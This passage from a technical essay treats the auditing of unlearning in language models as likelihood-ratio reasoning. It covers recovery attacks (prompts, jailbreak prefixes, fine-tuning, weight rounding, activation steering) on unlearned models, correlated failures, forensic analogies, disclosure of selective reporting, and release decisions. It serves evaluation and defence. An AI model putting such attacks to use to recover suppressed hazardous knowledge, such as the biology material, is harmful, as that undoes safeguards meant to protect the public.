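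Such an overlap could make repeated failures much weaker evidence. Suppose that five prompt attacks each have a detection probability of 0.3. If they fail independently, five failures have an *L* of 5.9, which raises the probability that the model lacks the knowledge from 10% to 40%. If instead the five attacks all succeed or fail together on 80% of models that have the knowledge, and are independent on the rest, the correlation between any two results is 0.8. *L* is then 1.7, and the probability rises from 10% to only 16%. If the five always succeed or fail together, *L* is 1.4, the same as for one attack.

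An attack's type doesn't reliably predict which other attacks will give similar results. Pruning (deleting the least important weights) and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text are both tampering attacks, but their results resembled those of prompt attacks that don't use gradients. The results of the two types of fine-tuning on biology texts were less similar to each other than the results of prompt attacks were to those of attacks on internal activations. A tester who runs a prompt search, pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning may therefore learn little more than from the prompt search alone, even though the three procedures are quite different.

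Combining attack types helps somewhat. Che and colleagues tried to predict the best result that any input-space attack would achieve on a model from the results of a few other attacks. Allowing tampering attacks among four predictors raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. They consider this gain a conservative estimate because the input-space attacks they used as predictors were so similar to the ones they were predicting. A new real-world attack may be much less similar.

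### A prompt failure after a fine-tuning failure

Fine-tuning did at least as well as the five input-space attacks on 64 of these 65 models, and at least as well as the UK AI Security Institute's private attack on 60. So once fine-tuning has failed to extract the knowledge, a failed prompt attack should add little evidence that the model lacks it.

To put a rough limit on how much, suppose that fine-tuning misses the knowledge in 20% (an invented figure) of the models that have it. Prompts beat fine-tuning on 1 model in 65, or 1.54%. Even if they recovered the knowledge in all such cases, they would succeed on at most 1.54/20, or 7.7%, of the models on which fine-tuning fails. The prompt failure would then have an *L* of at most 1.08. For the Institute's attack, which beat fine-tuning on 5 models in 65, the limit is 1.6. These limits are generous, because an attack can beat fine-tuning by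 a point or two without recovering the knowledge.

The earlier estimate of 1.13 for a round of prompt attacks doesn't apply here because it came from seven models on which tampering had succeeded, and tampering has failed on the tester's model. The only model in Che and colleagues' table where tampering failed is TAR, and prompts failed on it too.

The order of the attacks changes how much each one adds but not the total. Suppose that fine-tuning extracts the knowledge from 80% of the models that have it, that prompts extract it from 10%, and that prompts never succeed where fine-tuning fails. If both attacks fail, a tester who starts with fine-tuning gets an *L* of 5 from it and 1 from the prompts. A tester who starts with prompts gets 1.11 from them and 4.5 from fine-tuning. The product is 5 in either order.

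Treating these two attacks as independent would give an *L* of 5.6, which is a small error because prompts are weak attacks. The error is much larger with two strong attacks. If both have a detection probability of 0.8 and always succeed on the same models, two failures have an *L* of 5, but assuming independence would give 25.

### Four different attacks on one broken model

Attacks can look different and still fail for the same reason. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, to unlearn computer code and abstracts of scientific papers through 100 successive requests. Its accuracy on that material fell from 78.9% to zero. They then tried to recover the material in five ways.

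| Attack | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 0.00% |
| Five examples of the target material in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Reworded inputs | 0.03% |
| A jailbreak prefix | 0.03% |
| Fine-tuning on the target material | 78.21% |

If a tester had run only the first four attacks and given each a detection probability of 0.5, multiplying their likelihood ratios would have given an *L* of 16 and raised a 10% prior to 64%.

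However, the model had lost much more than the target material. Xu and colleagues classify its state as catastrophic forgetting, in which performance also collapses on material the model was meant to keep. After the same number of requests at a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on that material fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and accuracy on school-level math problems fell from 39.6% to zero. The four attacks changed the weights little or not at all, so none of them could repair the model. As with the damaged TAR model, the attacks' combined *L* is close to 1, and a few harmless questions would have revealed the damage.

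The success of fine-tuning is inconclusive too, because the researchers trained the model on the same material they tested it on. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the broken model on other data. The next table gives its accuracy on the target material, in percent. The columns show the amount of training data relative to the size of the target set.

| Training data | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
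| Target material | 67.3 | 75.8 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| Retained material | 0.05 | 11.2 | 45.2 | 75.9 |
| Unrelated material | 0.02 | 6.5 | 38.8 | 65.7 |

Unrelated material can't have taught the model the contents of particular abstracts, so the 65.7% is better evidence that something useful had survived. But what survived could be a general ability to handle abstracts and code rather than knowledge of the specific documents. To tell which, we would need the score of a working model never trained on those documents.

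Xu and colleagues also used an unlearning method called WAGLE, which changes only the most influential weights. It lowered accuracy on the target material to 27.8%, while accuracy on retained material stayed at 51.4%. Fine-tuning on unrelated material then raised the target score to only 31.5%. This one failure, on a model that still works reasonably well, is more informative than the four failures on the broken model. It is still limited evidence that the knowledge is absent, because unrelated material was the least efficient training data in the previous table.

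### One success among many failures

If several attacks fail and one succeeds, the tester has to compare how probable that whole pattern is under each hypothesis. If false recoveries are possible, the answer can depend on whether the tester assumes the attacks are independent.

Suppose nine attacks each have a detection probability of 0.5 and a false-recovery probability of 0.02. One succeeds and eight fail. If the attacks are independent, this pattern has a probability of 0.02 × 0.98⁸, or 0.0170, when the knowledge is absent, and 0.5⁹, or 0.00195, when it is present. The likelihood ratio *L* is 8.7, so the eight failures seem to outweigh the success.

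Suppose that each attack succeeds 90% of the time against shallow suppression and 10% of the time against deep suppression, and that the two are equally likely. Each attack's overall detection probability is still 0.5. But one success in nine attacks is about what deep suppression would produce, so the probability of the pattern if the knowledge is present rises to 0.0215. *L* falls to 0.8, and the results together slightly favor presence.

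Checking the success matters more than either assumption. Suppose the tester applies a check that passes every genuine recovery but only one in a hundred false ones, for instance by running the same attack on a model that never saw the material. If the success passes, *L* falls by a factor of 100, to 0.087 with independent attacks and 0.008 with a shared cause, so the results favor presence by factors of 11 and 126 respectively.

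The attacks on TAR produced a mixed result of this kind. Che and colleagues report that one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, although their table shows only 8, from 0.28 to 0.36. Either rise is too small to count as a clear recovery, but recording all nine attacks as failures would discard the most informative result. Qi and colleagues later recovered most of the knowledge from the released TAR model, which suggests that the small rise was a real sign of remaining knowledge.

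### Evidence that isn't an attack

Measurements of a model's internal states can go into the same calculation if the tester can estimate how probable each measurement is under each hypothesis. The method of Peleg and colleagues could provide such measurements. It looks at how a subject's name changes the internal state, and these changes scatter if the model doesn't know the subject. To separate Harry Potter from invented authors, the researchers picked the layer with the largest difference for each measure, but a fixed layer about 80% of the way through the network also worked.

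That result shows how the measurement behaves when a model has never learned a subject and when it knows the subject openly. An auditor of an unlearned model also needs to know how the measurement behaves when the model has the knowledge but suppresses it. RMU's random push, for example, could scatter the model's internal states without removing any knowledge.

Suppose the states scatter in 95% of models that lack the knowledge and in 5% of those that show it openly. A scattered reading then has an *L* of 0.95/0.05, or 19, and raises a 10% prior to 68%. But if the states also scatter in 60% of models that suppress the knowledge, the correct *L* for an unlearned model is 0.95/0.6, or 1.6, and the prior rises to only 15%. A reading that isn't scattered favors presence by 0.4/0.05, a factor of 8, so with these invented rates the measurement is much better at revealing suppression than at confirming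 removal.

Peleg and colleagues found a likely example of the former. Gradient ascent reduced the overlap between one Llama 3 model's answers and the correct ones to zero, but two of the study's measures of scatter hardly changed.

They also tested whether scatter after unlearning predicts the success of attacks. They applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then attacked the resulting models in four ways. The table lists the rank correlation between scatter and attack success for each attack where it was significant, based on 44 or 45 cases.

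| Attack | What the researchers measured | Correlation with attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Distance between the average changes for different groups of questions | −0.51 |
| Optimized suffix | Spread of the internal states themselves | +0.45 |
| Activation steering | Spread of the changes | +0.48 |
| Membership inference (guessing whether a text was in the training data) | All measures | None significant |

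More scatter went with less recovery when the attack put examples in the prompt, but with more recovery for the next two attacks. Peleg and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that examples work only if the model still has a coherent direction for the subject, while the other two attacks search or alter the internal states directly and may have more ways to succeed when those states are dispersed. The correlation can also change sign within a single attack. For the optimized suffix, a different measure of scatter had a correlation of −0.85 with recovery at one late layer, though only 11 cases had the necessary data.

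The factor a scattered reading contributes to the total therefore depends on the measure, the layer and the attacks the tester has already run. Continuing the example, suppose that an attack with examples in the prompt fails on 90% of suppressing models with scattered states and 60% of other suppressing models, and always fails when the knowledge is absent. Its failure alone has an *L* of 1.28. After a scattered reading, the *L* is only 1.11, because failure was already likely even if the model was suppressing the knowledge.

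## How should an auditor report the result and act on it?

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has used an ordinary unlearning method on a set of unrelated facts and wants to know whether they are gone. The auditor first confirms that the method changed the model's weights. Some methods only add instructions to the prompt or change how the model chooses its words, and *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that anyone with the weights of such a model can recover the information immediately. The auditor then uses the record of similar methods to set a 10% prior probability that the facts are gone.

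A suite of prompt attacks fails. Prompts rarely work on unlearned models, so this failure has an *L* of only 1.1.

The auditor then fine-tunes the model on half of the facts and tests it on the other half. To find out how well this attack works, the auditor has run it on 30 control models with the facts deliberately hidden in them and on 20 that never saw the facts. It succeeded on 27 of the 30, so *d* is 0.9. It never appeared to succeed on the other 20, but 20 models are too few to show that *f* is zero. The auditor sets *f* to 1/20, following a convention that *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) uses when a test produces no false positives. The attack's failure on the audited model then has an *L* of 0.95/0.1, or 9.5.

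A third attack, which alters the model's internal activations, also fails. It tends to miss knowledge in the same models as fine-tuning does, so given the earlier failures, this one raises the odds that the model lacks the knowledge by a factor of only 1.3.

| Failed attack | Factor it adds | *L* so far | Absence, from a 10% prior | Absence, from an 80% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt suite | 1.1 | 1.1 | 10.9% | 81.5% |
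| Fine-tuning, tested on held-out facts | 9.5 | 10.45 | 53.7% | 97.7% |
| Altered activations | 1.3 | 13.6 | 60.2% | 98.2% |

A prior of 80% might suit a model trained on filtered data, although the factors for such a model would probably differ. With the 10% prior, there is still a 40% chance that the model has the facts.

To raise the probability that the model lacks the facts from 10% to 95%, the auditor would need an *L* of 171. Models that lack the facts withstand all the attacks in this suite 95% of the time, so models that have them would have to do so no more than 0.95/171, or less than 0.6%, of the time. In this audit the figure is 0.95/13.6, or 7%. A fourth attack could raise *L* to 171 only if it succeeded on at least 92% of the models that have the facts and have withstood the first three.

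### Reporting the likelihood ratio separately

Forensic scientists have a similar reporting problem when they look for a trace and don't find one. In *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, Thompson and Scurich (2018) call this negative forensic evidence and warn that dismissing it with the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can be misleading.

Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2019), in *More on the question 'When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?'*, discuss a case in which prosecutors claim that a man attacked a woman, who spat on his T-shirt. Police arrest him 20 minutes later in the same shirt. He says he never met her, and the laboratory finds only his own DNA on the shirt. If *t* is the probability that the laboratory would find none of her DNA even though she had spat on him, the result favors his account by a factor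 of 1/*t*. With an invented *t* of 0.05, the factor is 20. The same formula applies to a failed extraction attack without false recoveries, with *t* in place of 1 − *d*.

In another case, everyone agrees that an attacker spat on the woman, and the question is whether the suspect was the attacker. The laboratory finds only her DNA on her shirt. If the suspect and an unknown attacker were equally likely to leave DNA, the likelihood ratio is 1. Finding no foreign DNA was useful evidence about whether the attack happened as described, but it can't identify the attacker. Similarly, a failed extraction is evidence about whether a model has a fact, but it may not help determine whether the developer filtered the fact out of the training data or removed it afterwards. An audit report therefore has to state which two hypotheses its *L* compares.

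Background information can also make a result worthless. Taroni and colleagues note that a clean T-shirt would be uninformative if the suspect had changed clothes after the incident. An audit has the same problem if the developer releases a version of the model that the auditor didn't test.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, argue that scientists should always give courts the likelihood ratio and explain how they obtained it. They agree with their critics that a court should examine the basis for the number before accepting it. Scientists leave out the prior because the laboratory knows how often its test misses a trace, while the court also hears the witnesses. An auditor likewise knows how the attacks perform, but the developer may know more about the training data, and a regulator may have seen many similar models.

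Separate reporting matters for successes too. In the audit above, a successful fine-tuning attack would have multiplied the odds of presence by 0.9/0.05, or 18. That raises the chance that the model has the facts from 90% to 99.4%, but for a heavily filtered model with odds of presence of 1 to 100, it raises the chance to only 15%. An auditor who reported just "99.4%" would mislead someone who applied the figure to the second model.

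It is unclear whether lay readers can use such numbers. *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence* (Thompson, Scurich and colleagues, 2017) describes two jury simulations in which investigators found no gunshot residue on a defendant accused of firing a gun. The researchers varied how informative the negative result was, and juries in the first simulation adjusted their verdicts in the appropriate direction. Forensic scientists also use verbal scales, and a 2025 workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, considered the clarity of both formats. A phrase such as "moderate support" may help a reader, but it should accompany the number rather than replace it, because a reader can't multiply a phrase by a prior.

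### Showing a range of answers

A single posterior hides how much it depends on the auditor's estimates. If *d* were below 0.76, fine-tuning would have succeeded on 27 or more of the 30 control models less than 5% of the time, so 0.76 is a reasonable low estimate. The entire suite might also have a blind spot, with probability *w*, because the audited model hides the facts in a way that none of the controls did. Then

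*L* = 0.95 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *d*) / 1.43),

where 1.43 is the product of the factors from the other two attacks. The table gives the probability of absence for several priors.

| *d* for fine-tuning | *w* | *L* | 5% prior | 10% prior | 30% prior | 80% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 13.6 | 42% | 60% | 85% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 23% | 39% | 71% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 13% | 23% | 54% | 92% |
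| 0.76 | 0 | 5.7 | 23% | 39% | 71% | 96% |
| 0.76 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 17% | 30% | 62% | 94% |
| 0.76 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 11% | 20% | 49% | 90% |

A 10% chance of a shared blind spot lowers the result about as much as the drop in *d* from 0.9 to 0.76. More control models would narrow the range for *d*, but they would help with *w* only if the facts were hidden in them in new ways. The auditor can defend saying that the failures multiply the odds that the knowledge is absent by between 2.3 and 13.6. A reader with a 10% prior that it is absent can't reach 95% even at the top of this range.

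### Publishing only the failures

Taroni and colleagues use a car crash to show that negative evidence and missing evidence mean different things. The defendant's car is red, and the plaintiff has produced no evidence of red paint on the other car. The evidence is negative if an investigator examined the other car and found no red paint, and missing if nobody looked or nobody reported what they found.

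A developer who publishes only failed attacks withholds some of the evidence, whether negative or positive. Suppose the developer runs ten independent attacks, each of which succeeds on half of the models that have the knowledge and never produces a false recovery. The developer publishes three failures and doesn't mention the other seven attacks. A reader who takes the three failures at face value calculates an *L* of 2³, or 8, which raises a 10% prior that the model lacks the knowledge to 47%.

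But a developer with ten attacks to choose from can nearly always find three that failed. If the model has the knowledge, the probability of at least three failures is

1 − (1 + 10 + 45)/1024 = 0.945.

If the model lacks the knowledge, the probability of at least three failures in ten attacks is 1. The published report therefore has an *L* of about 1.06, which raises the probability that the model lacks the knowledge from 10% to 10.5%. If all ten attacks had failed and the reader had known that there were only ten, *L* would have been 1,024. A reader who learns that the developer ran ten attacks and published three should also ask why the developer would leave out the other seven if they had failed too.

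Testing many versions of a model has a similar effect. Suppose a method removes the facts either from every version or from none. If it doesn't work, each version has an independent 7% chance of withstanding the audit's three attacks. A developer who can try ten versions and publish whichever passes then has a 52% chance of getting a clean result from a method that doesn't work. For a reader who doesn't know about the earlier versions, the clean result has an *L* of about 1.9 instead of 13.6. If the reader learns about those versions, the successful attacks on them are strong evidence against the method.

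To let readers calculate *L*, an audit report should disclose:

- every attack the testers ran, with its score, including attacks that succeeded, crashed or gave unclear results
- the budget for each attack, such as the number of tries, training steps and settings
- the stopping rule, and how many versions of the model the developer tested
- which attacks, questions and wordings the developer used to guide the unlearning
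- how each attack performed on control models with and without the knowledge
- the threshold for success, and whether the testers chose it before seeing the results

Attacks that guided development need separate treatment because training against a test can make the test less reliable. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible the target knowledge remained inside 398 public unlearned models. Training models against this measure lowered their audit scores, but the models recovered more knowledge under attack. If such training cut an attack's *d* from 0.9 to 0.2 (an invented drop), a failure would have an *L* of 1.2 instead of 9.5.

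An audit can miss remaining knowledge if its questions use only the phrasings from training. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with a reference model retrained without the facts. Models that looked adequate on the training phrasings still gave much higher probability to paraphrases of the facts than the reference did. With methods that train against particular texts, including gradient ascent and NPO, the paraphrases revealed remaining knowledge in 77–87% of candidate models.

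Gulati and Wunder show why the controls belong in the report. They ran membership inference, a test of whether a text was in the training data, on models retrained without the texts being tested. A retrained model should score about 0.5, which means the test can't distinguish those texts from others the model wasn't trained on. One model scored 0.257 on one benchmark. The comparison texts came from a different population, and replacing them with texts from the same pool moved the score to 0.523. Without the control, an auditor would have rejected a model that had never been fine-tuned on the texts.

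They also fixed their tolerances before the confirmatory runs and required each model to pass separate checks for membership, targeted change and general performance. No configuration they tried of the three unlearning methods passed every check on their validated benchmark. Some badly damaged models would have passed if membership had been the only check. Choosing thresholds in advance prevents testers from adjusting them to fit the results, but the thresholds can still be poor. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, only 3 of 820 candidates met a set of fixed thresholds, which the paper attributes to the thresholds rather than the methods.

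Disclosure also depends on trust between the model owner and the auditor. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, note that a dishonest owner can falsify evidence of unlearning, that a curious auditor can learn private details about the training data, and that the field has no agreed scheme for such audits. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) likewise calls agreeing on criteria an important challenge for researchers and regulators, and adds that even retraining from scratch can't prove deletion to an outside observer. An auditor who runs the attacks independently leaves the developer one less opportunity to report selectively, but still has to verify that the developer supplied the right model.

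### What did the tests of KUDA cover?

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces and tests an unlearning method of the same name. The method finds layers that seem to store facts and changes their weights to move the model's internal state for the target text away from where it was. It also filters out changes that would damage retained knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, KUDA lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.8% to 29.9%, while general knowledge fell by only one percentage point.

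Fang and colleagues describe their robustness tests as a check on whether the knowledge persists in the weights. They used membership inference, prompts that emphasize key words, and rounding the weights to 8 and 4 bits. They did not test fine-tuning, although they mention in their review of earlier work that fine-tuning on retained text can restore supposedly removed information.

The keyword attack had a useful positive control, because it raised the accuracy of RMU models above that of models never trained on the target texts. KUDA models stayed below that level. Rounding left KUDA's biology score on Zephyr almost unchanged, at 29.9% with 8 bits and 29.3% with 4, but the reported rounding results cover only KUDA, so they don't show that rounding would have recovered knowledge from models treated with another method.

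Some of KUDA's results look too good. On questions about news articles, the KUDA model scored 0.26 for word overlap with the right answers, while a model never trained on the articles scored 33.3 because some answers are easy to guess or infer. Like RULE-GradDiff, KUDA seems to have suppressed even answers that the model could have produced without the articles. This also makes the never-trained model a lenient benchmark for attacks, because an attack could recover some knowledge from the KUDA model and still leave its score below 33.3. The paper's summary score doesn't reflect the excess suppression because it doesn't penalize scoring below a never-trained model.

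As an illustration, if the keyword attack has a *d* of 0.5 and rounding adds a factor of 1.2, the two failures have a combined *L* of 2.4 and raise a 10% prior to 21%. A failed fine-tuning attack with a *d* of 0.9, if independent of the others, would have raised the estimate to 73%. The omitted test could have contributed more evidence than the tests in the paper. Nothing suggests that Fang and colleagues ran it and withheld the result, so the published failures keep their weight, which is small.

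### Error rates without a prior

Some statisticians would rather not put a probability on absence. The prior in the audit came from a handful of related cases, and another auditor could choose a different one. Frequentist methods instead describe how often a test procedure would give a wrong result, and testers can check that rate on control models.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses this approach to test formal guarantees. Under such a guarantee, the probabilities of any test result on an unlearned model and on a retrained one differ by at most a factor of e^*ε*, where *ε* is a parameter of the guarantee, ignoring a small allowance for exceptions. If an attack succeeded on 40% of unlearned models and 5% of retrained ones (invented rates), the ratio would be 8, so *ε* would have to be at least ln 8, or about 2.1, before allowing for sampling error.

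The audit produced very small lower bounds for methods with rigorous guarantees and large ones for several methods without them. According to the paper's summary, the small bounds "do not falsify" the guarantees. This wording is right because a weak attack also produces a small bound.

Audits can also disagree. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, tested ten methods on six datasets and concluded that methods based on fine-tuning can unlearn effectively. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, however, found large bounds for fine-tuning on retained data. Both studies found that methods based on second derivatives of the loss perform poorly, even though some of them have formal certificates. The disagreement may reflect different versions of fine-tuning or different standards of success. Readers could compare the studies more easily if both reported detection rates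 on the same control models.

In the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing, a claim gains support by passing a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. The suite in the worked audit had a 93% chance of finding the facts if they were there. That sounds like a severe test, so an auditor could credit the clean result and report the 93% without choosing a prior.

Bayesians reply that people will read the 93% as the probability that the facts are gone. In the worked audit that probability is only 60%, because few unlearned models lack the facts. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs the 60% figure, and can't calculate it without the 10% prior.

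Severe testing needs the same estimate of how often a model with the knowledge would escape, which is the hardest part of the problem. If a developer trained the model against the attacks, both the severity of the test and *L* fall. The methods differ mainly in how they handle uncertainty about that estimate. For the fine-tuning attack, a frequentist might use the lower bound of 0.76 for *d*, which gives an *L* of 4.0. A Bayesian with a uniform prior for *d* would use 28/32, or 0.875, which gives 7.6. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 171 models escape, a frequentist would need 511 control models without a single escape, compared with 169 under the uniform prior.

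In the Bayesian calculation, a hundred failures have the same weight whether the auditor planned a hundred tries or stopped because the money ran out, provided the report includes every try. A frequentist error rate, however, depends on the stopping rule. Reporting that rule along with the pass rates for models with and without the knowledge (here 7% and 95%) lets readers use either approach.

### From a probability to a decision

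Whether 60% is enough depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let *C*ₚ be the cost of releasing a model that still has the knowledge, and *C*ₐ the cost of withholding one that lacks it. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

P(Absent) / P(Present) > *C*ₚ / *C*ₐ.

The ratio of the costs therefore sets the required posterior odds, and dividing it by the prior odds gives the required *L*.

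| *C*ₚ / *C*ₐ | Required probability of absence | *L* needed from a 10% prior | *L* needed from an 80% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9 | none |
| 19 | 95% | 171 | 4.75 |
| 99 | 99% | 891 | 25 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 8,991 | 250 |

With an *L* of 13.6 and a 10% prior, the developer should release the model if the two errors are equally bad, but not if a mistaken release is 19 times as bad as the other error. The same audit result can therefore justify release when the knowledge in question is a trivial fact but not when it is technical detail about a weapon. A fixed standard such as 95% also implies a judgment about how much worse one error is than the other, even if nobody has stated it.

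The developer may be able to pay for another test before deciding. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models this choice for a regulator that chooses how many independent inspections to pay for and penalizes developers it catches. Assuming independence overstates the value of further tests when attacks tend to miss the same knowledge.

For the earlier model with a 60% probability of absence, suppose that a mistaken release is 19 times as costly as a mistaken refusal. An attack that would find the knowledge in half of the remaining cases where it is present isn't worth running alone, because the developer would withhold the model whatever the result. Failure would raise the probability of absence only to 75%, and success would show that the model has the knowledge. An attack that would find the knowledge in 95% of those cases could change the decision, because its failure would raise the probability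 to 97% and justify release. Allowing for the chance that the attack misses something, and assuming no false recoveries, running it reduces the expected cost by about 0.22 × *C*ₐ, so the developer should run it if it costs less than that.

An audit is also less useful when the developer can easily retrain the model without the material. Becker and Liebig argue that evaluation is unsuitable in practice if unlearning and testing together take more resources than retraining from scratch. They rarely do when the material was in a large model's original training data. But if it entered through a small fine-tuning run, the developer may be able to repeat the run without it and, as Gulati and Wunder point out, simply deploy the retrained model.
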